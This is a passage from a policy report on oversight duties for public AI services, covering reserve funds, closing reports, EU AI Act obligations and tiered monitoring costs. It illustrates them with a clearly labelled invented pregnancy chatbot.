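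American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect just because a company has filed for bankruptcy, so the right is safer with an earlier trigger, such as three days without service or a missed monthly copy of the records.

In Rwanda, a step-in right could have let the ministry keep the call centre open while it looked for an operator. Steiny Wellsjo and colleagues attribute much of Babyl's advantage to better communication, and suggest that its quiet call centre was important. If they are right, the most valuable part of Babyl was its clinicians talking to patients by phone, which the ministry could have continued without Babylon's AI, though it would have had to pay over 600 staff.

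### A reserve fund

The fifth part is a reserve, which the funder should hold because money in the supplier's account may go to its creditors. For the district chatbot, the funder holds $20,000 on top of the $600,000 budget, enough to call all 2,000 women if the supplier suddenly shuts down. Keeping the chatbot running for three months would cost $100,000, which is hard to justify when the clinics are open and the chatbot's benefit is unproven.

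Babyl had a stronger case for a larger fund because it diagnosed people and prescribed medicine. A reserve could have paid for an orderly handover of patients and records, and given Byamukama more time to find an investor. It could not have made a loss-making service profitable, and without published costs nobody can tell how large it needed to be.

Money held in reserve could also have paid Ed's supervisors to stay for a few weeks, but this was hard to justify without evidence that the chatbot was beneficial.

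### The closing report

The last part is a public closing report on the service's use, results, costs, harms and reasons for ending. The deployer writes it, because a failed supplier may have no staff left to do so. If the office has published its quarterly reports, they already contain most of the content, even if the supplier collapses suddenly.

A closing report would not have kept Babyl or Ed running, but it could have shown other governments what a Babyl consultation cost in Rwanda and why no investor came forward. In Los Angeles, it could have given the number of families who used Ed. A criminal investigation might have forced the district to leave out some details of the procurement, but probably not the number of families.

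This is the invented report for the district chatbot, published in September 2028.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | A chatbot that answered questions about pregnancy by text message, from 1 January 2027 to 30 June 2028 |
| Reason for ending | The benefit was too small to justify the cost |
| Use | 100,000 women offered the chatbot; 20,000 sent a message (target 30,000); 6,000 still used it after 30 days (target 12,000) |
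| Result | Four visits attended by 45 percent of 1,530 women with the chatbot and 44 percent of 1,530 without it; the true effect is probably between a fall of 2.5 points and a rise of 4.6 |
| Cost | $600,000, or $30 per user, plus $10,000 for closing calls; midwives also spent about 420 hours reading answers, which the budget left out |
| Unsafe answers | 36 in a random sample of 9,000, which suggests between 500 and 1,000 over the whole period |
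| Severe incidents | One: the chatbot told a woman with a severe headache to rest, and she later needed emergency care; she and her baby recovered |
| Women still using it | Staff phoned 1,000 and reached 870; midwives are looking for the other 130 at check-ups |
| Data | The supplier deleted all messages by 31 July 2028, and the auditor checked 200 accounts; the office keeps coded records until 2033 |
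| Reserve | $10,000 of $20,000 returned to the funder |
| Advice to others | Find out how many women will sign up before paying for 18 months; have midwives check the advice on headaches and swelling first |

Among women with the chatbot, 45 percent made four visits, which met the threshold in the register entry, so the head of maternal health proposed renewal. The funder refused because 44 percent of women without the chatbot had done the same. The office valued a one-point rise at $200,000 a year, half the cost of running the chatbot. The trial could not rule out a rise of two points or more, which would have covered the cost. Another district with a cheaper chatbot could reasonably try again, starting from these figures.

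## Who can impose these duties and what they cost

In the invented example, the district health office registers its chatbot, tests it and publishes the results partly because its funder withholds some of the money until it does. Few real deployers face such pressure. It could come from a ministry, a funder, a public buyer, a legislature or the company whose AI model the service runs on.

### Who has leverage

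A health ministry can refuse to let a service recruit women in its clinics or look up their records. This gives it power over projects that foreign donors fund, as Uganda's moratorium showed, but mostly before launch. If approval lapsed after 18 months unless the deployer submitted a usage audit, the ministry would keep that power until the service ended. A ministry has much less control over an app that women find and install themselves.

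The Center for Global Development suggests that funders use its playbook to define a good evaluation and encourage grantees to carry one out. Funders could go further and withhold the last tenth of a grant until the closing report is public, because they have little influence after the final payment.

Funders can also check whether a service suits its users before they pay for it. In *Why Many AI Pilots Stall and What We Can Do Differently*, Bhardwaj describes a farming service in Africa and India whose long texts were in languages many farmers did not speak, and whose photo uploads failed on poor connections. His organisation, Wadhwani AI Global, and the consultancy FSG are exploring a playbook and a test environment to find such problems earlier. Both organisations would presumably benefit if funders used these tools, but the problems he describes match the design–reality gaps that Heeks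 found in e-government.

Some funders now pay for the evaluation itself. Wellcome, a British health foundation, launched the $60 million Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative with the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries. EVAH's first call, set out in J-PAL's *Request for Proposals*, covers tools that help frontline health workers make clinical decisions in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The district chatbot would not qualify because it advises patients. Grants are worth up to $1 million or $3 million, depending on the type of evaluation, according to the listings site Granted AI. At $3 million each, the whole fund would pay for 20 evaluations.

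A public buyer can write many of these duties into its contract, though a single district may be too small a customer to negotiate them. Several districts could agree on one set of terms, or a ministry could set the terms for them. But a contract that binds the supplier does not make the buyer publish its own results.

Legislatures can bind ministries and buyers as well as companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, asks companies that offer "high-impact" AI, including some systems for healthcare and for assessing pupils, to try to assess the effects on people's rights beforehand. Public bodies must give preference to assessed products when they buy. This rule is fairly gentle, since a company can skip the assessment and accept the disadvantage in public purchasing. Laws also need someone to check compliance, as Chile's transparency council does for central government's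 disclosures about automated systems.

The company whose model a service runs on can set terms of use and cut off customers who break them. It can also see how much its customers use the model. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop suggest that governments ask for such figures by sector and region. But the company cannot see whether a woman went to her check-up, and it usually earns more when people use the model more. It would help the district chatbot most by giving the office advance notice of a new model, so that the office could rerun its test questions first. A deployer can avoid the company altogether by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

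### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, or AI used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring, grading pupils or deciding who gets public benefits.

The provider must collect and review experience of the system in use, following a written monitoring plan. The Act originally told the Commission to issue a binding template for this plan. The amended text asks for guidance with a template, due by 2 September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

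The deployer has its own list of duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*:

- assign competent people to oversee the system, with the authority to do so
- monitor how it operates, and suspend it if it may present a risk
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them
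- if it is a public body, not use a system that is missing from the EU's database

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most listed systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to describe how long and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it might harm those people, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Charities may be covered too, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* counts education, healthcare and social services as public services.

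These duties cover oversight and harm fairly well but do much less to show whether anyone used or benefited from a service. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months could not give an auditor the full record of an 18-month service, and the rule does not cover logs that only the supplier holds. The impact assessment must state the intended period of use, but the service does not have to end when that period is over. Neither article requires the deployer to measure benefits or publish a closing report.

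### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready, as Cooley (2026), a law firm, explains. The dates that matter most here are:

- **2 August 2026 (unchanged):** new chatbots have to tell people that they are talking to an AI.
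- **2 December 2027:** the rules start for listed uses, such as benefits and education.
- **2 August 2028:** they start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** public authorities' older high-risk systems have to comply.

Other high-risk systems already on the market have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the rules start. Cooley's table gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that date in the rule on systems already in use.

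Short deployments could therefore avoid the high-risk rules completely. If a city launched an 18-month trial of a benefits algorithm in November 2027, the trial would end in May 2029, more than a year before the city had to comply.

### Health, education and benefits services outside the high-risk rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* give examples of what the list covers. The guidelines were still a draft when the public consultation ended in July 2026. The table draws on the Commission's pages on public services and education.

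| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Recommending whether a person gets unemployment benefit; flagging applications for a fraud check | Suggesting support services that fit a person's needs; summarising medical reports for a case handler who also reviews them |
| Education | Grading work that counts towards a final mark; placing students in a course level | Answering applicants' questions about admission; language apps that students choose to use |
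| Health | Ranking patients in an emergency department; judging urgency in a mental health crisis chat | Booking appointments; finding people who need preventive care, without affecting who gets it |

Medical AI can also be high-risk as a product. According to a lawyer quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, this applies roughly to devices that need approval from an independent assessor.

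Amsterdam's Smart Check, which marked welfare applications for investigation, would clearly be high-risk. A European version of New York's MyCity chatbot probably would not be, because it gave general information and made no decisions. FarmerChat would not be either, since farming advice is not on the list of high-risk uses.

Ed, the Los Angeles chatbot, is harder to classify. The Act covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a pupil's learning, and Ed was supposed to tell pupils where they were falling behind. But the draft excludes several tools that give feedback, as long as teachers don't use that feedback for grades. Whether the same software is high-risk could therefore depend on how each teacher uses it.

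The district chatbot would probably fall outside the list if it only gave general information about pregnancy. If it told a woman who was bleeding whether she needed emergency care, it would come close to triage and might count as a medical device. The office cannot fully control this, because women will ask about bleeding whatever the chatbot is intended for.

So the law mainly covers AI that makes or shapes official decisions. Many publicised deployments answer questions instead, and the main European duty for those is to tell users they are talking to an AI.

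### Connecting monitoring to decisions

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link different kinds of monitoring data to each other and to decisions. Usage figures show how many people a fault could reach, incident reports show what went wrong, and outcome data show how much it mattered. Each is hard to interpret alone, because ten complaints mean something different in a service with 100 users than in one with a million.

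One example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines data on how medicines affect the population with reports from individual doctors, and can then add a warning or remove a medicine from sale. There is also evidence that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. That is a reason for caution about AI services in poorer countries, where a regulator may receive good reports but lack the staff to act on them.

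The district office could use the women's antenatal card numbers to link its own conversation and hospital data at low cost. If 12 of the 200 women who mention a danger sign in a month went to hospital as emergencies within a week, a midwife could read their conversations in under half an hour. Those conversations are more likely than most to reveal a serious fault. The women would have to consent to the link, and somebody would have to protect a file showing who asked about bleeding and who went to hospital.

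The obstacles Stein and colleagues list include privacy, cost, commercial secrecy and the risk that incident reports teach criminals what works. Companies might volunteer some data, but they have less reason to when it would reflect badly on them.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Utah comes closest to the idea, because physicians go back to reviewing every case after a severe incident in its AI prescribing pilots. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's amendments give its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, inspection powers and a role in receiving serious incident reports from some providers. But many of Europe's reports would come from the duty on listed high-risk systems, and that duty now starts 16 months later than planned. Most governments in the OECD's survey also reported that they did not measure AI's impact, so they had little outcome data to connect.

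### The cost for the district chatbot

The full set of duties would cost the district office about $79,000, or 13 percent of the chatbot's $600,000 budget. Published prices for this kind of work are scarce, so this estimate uses invented ones: $10 an hour for midwives and clerks, $25 an hour for office staff, $400 a day for outside specialists and $10 for a phone call. The time for a register entry, three to five hours, comes from the British guidance. The other quantities come from the worked example or are assumptions.

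| Duty | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 80 office hours: 5 for the entry, 75 for the baseline, thresholds and contract terms | $2,000 |
| Usage audit | 15 specialist days; 200 calls to check that users exist | $8,000 |
| Impact test | 75 specialist days; 510 clerk hours to look up 3,060 women in the clinic registers | $35,100 |
| Error monitoring | 420 midwife hours to read answers and 180 for the test questions; 900 calls to users; 120 office hours for six quarterly reports | $18,000 |
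| Renewal decision | 40 office hours | $1,000 |
| Closure | 1,000 calls; 10 specialist days to check the deletion of data and the backup copy of the software; 40 office hours for the closing report | $15,000 |
| Total | | $79,100 |

The $60,000 set aside for evaluation and the $10,000 from the reserve for closing calls would cover all but about $9,000 of this. Nearly half of that $9,000 is for the time midwives spend reading answers.

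The specialists' daily rate affects the total most. If they charged $800 a day instead of $400, the total would rise to about $119,000, or 20 percent of the budget. If the clinic registers were unusable and staff had to phone all 3,060 women instead, the total would be about $105,000, or 17 percent. EVAH's grant limits are far higher, but they are maximums for research projects, not typical prices.

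The cost of these duties does not fall in proportion to the size of the service. A trial designed to detect a five-point rise in attendance needs 3,060 women whether the chatbot has 10,000 users or a million. The duties would add up to a small share of the cost of a $6 million service, but they would cost more than an entire $60,000 pilot.

### Three tiers of duty

Duties should therefore depend on how many people a service affects and how badly a mistake could harm them. The tiers below are this report's proposal and do not come from any law or funder's rules. Stakes are high if a wrong answer or decision could seriously damage someone's health, income, housing or schooling.

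| Tier | Services | Duties | Cost at the district's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low stakes, up to 10,000 people | Register entry with an owner and an end date; a count of users; a way to complain; a one-page closing report | About $1,000 |
| 2 | High stakes, up to 10,000 people; or low stakes, more than 10,000 | Also an independent usage audit, checks on real answers, incident reports, a renewal decision based on published evidence, and a closure plan | Up to $44,000 |
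| 3 | High stakes, more than 10,000 people | Also an impact test with a comparison group | About $79,000 |

The threshold of 10,000 is a judgement based on recruitment. Smaller services would often struggle to recruit 3,060 women early enough for a trial, though some could run a smaller test of what users learn or do.

The number should include everyone the service affects, not only the people who log in. Few people in the welfare department use Britain's fraud model, but it affects everyone who asks for an advance, so it belongs in tier 3. The funder or ministry should assign the tier before launch, based on the planned numbers, and move the service up if it passes the threshold for a higher tier.

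A deployer in any tier that publicly presents its service as a success should have to publish its user count and the evidence for the claim at the same time. This duty would have covered the British prototypes, Aigent and A-cubed, which were probably too small for heavier duties when the department promoted them.

### Small charities

Even tier 2 could be too expensive for a charity with a few staff. Suppose one spends $40,000 on a chatbot that gives 500 people legal advice about eviction. A mistake could cost somebody their home, so the chatbot is in tier 2. At the district's prices, its duties over a year might be:

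- $500 for registration
- $1,200 for three days of auditing
- $1,000 for a volunteer lawyer's assistant to read 250 answers a month
- $500 for quarterly reports
- $1,200 for closing calls and the closing report

This comes to $4,400, or 11 percent of the budget. The charity could afford it if the funder included it in the grant, but probably not if the funder imposed the duty without increasing the grant. Dementia Researcher's *Evidence for AI in health* reports that locally designed health tools often lack the money and support for evaluation. If the charity has to find the $4,400 itself, there will likely be fewer local services and more from large foreign suppliers.

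Some charities will still not be able to pay anyone to read the answers. If the advice is high-stakes, that is a good reason not to launch. A clinic would have the same reason not to offer a drug if it couldn't afford staff to watch for side effects.

### Reports that nobody uses

Deployers can fill in every form without learning anything, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. Entries in Britain's register stayed out of date after tools had closed, and most of the recently changed Dutch entries had no impact assessment filled in. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, finds that most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but often lack proof that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

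Fines are a weak remedy. If an authority checked one report in ten, a fine would have to exceed $80,000 to outweigh the $8,000 the district office could save by fabricating its usage audit, and a fine that large would ruin a small charity. It works better to withhold the last payment until the audit is submitted and to end the service if the renewal evidence is missing. The auditor can also ask the deployer to retrieve one week's logs on the spot, which tests the system rather than the written policy.

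Many tier 1 entries will go unread even so, but they would still give researchers a list of launches.

### Avoiding the label

Deployers will look for reasons to avoid a label that triggers expensive duties, as American agencies did when they reclassified their high-impact tools. Providers could do the same under the EU's rules, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the intended purpose they describe, and they can decide for themselves that a system performs only a minor task and is exempt.

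The Commission wanted to end the requirement for providers to register these exempt systems. Parliament and the member states refused, so providers still have to enter them in the EU's database in a simplified form, as Cooley reports. Registration lets journalists and regulators see which systems claimed the exemption, though it will not prevent bad decisions.

The proposed tiers give the deployer less discretion, because the funder or ministry decides how high the stakes are and the number of people comes from the usage audit. Deployers could still split a service into several small ones to stay under 10,000 people, so the funder should count services together if they have the same supplier and do the same job.

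### Moving to general chatbots

If these duties prevent the district chatbot from launching or cause it to close, women may ask a general chatbot instead. Its developer will not know which district they live in, and no midwife will read its answers. The duties could then make the women less safe, even if each duty is sensible.

How often this would happen is unknown, but the impact test helps answer the objection. Women in the comparison group can also use general chatbots, so the trial measures what the district's chatbot adds beyond them. If it adds a lot, the funder has a good reason to renew it, and women lose little from its closure if it adds almost nothing.

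This reply does not cover good services that never launch because the paperwork puts people off. The best protection for them is to keep tier 1 very light and let services begin there. The district office could have started with a few hundred women and had midwives approve every answer. The stakes would still have put the service in tier 2, but the bill would have been closer to the charity's than to $79,000.

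General chatbots are also subject to some supervision. Their developers screen some use, and the amended AI Act gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Stein and colleagues propose asking companies what people use their AI for, such as medical questions or therapy. A health ministry that knew even roughly how many pregnant women ask a general chatbot for advice could judge whether its own chatbot was replacing something worse.
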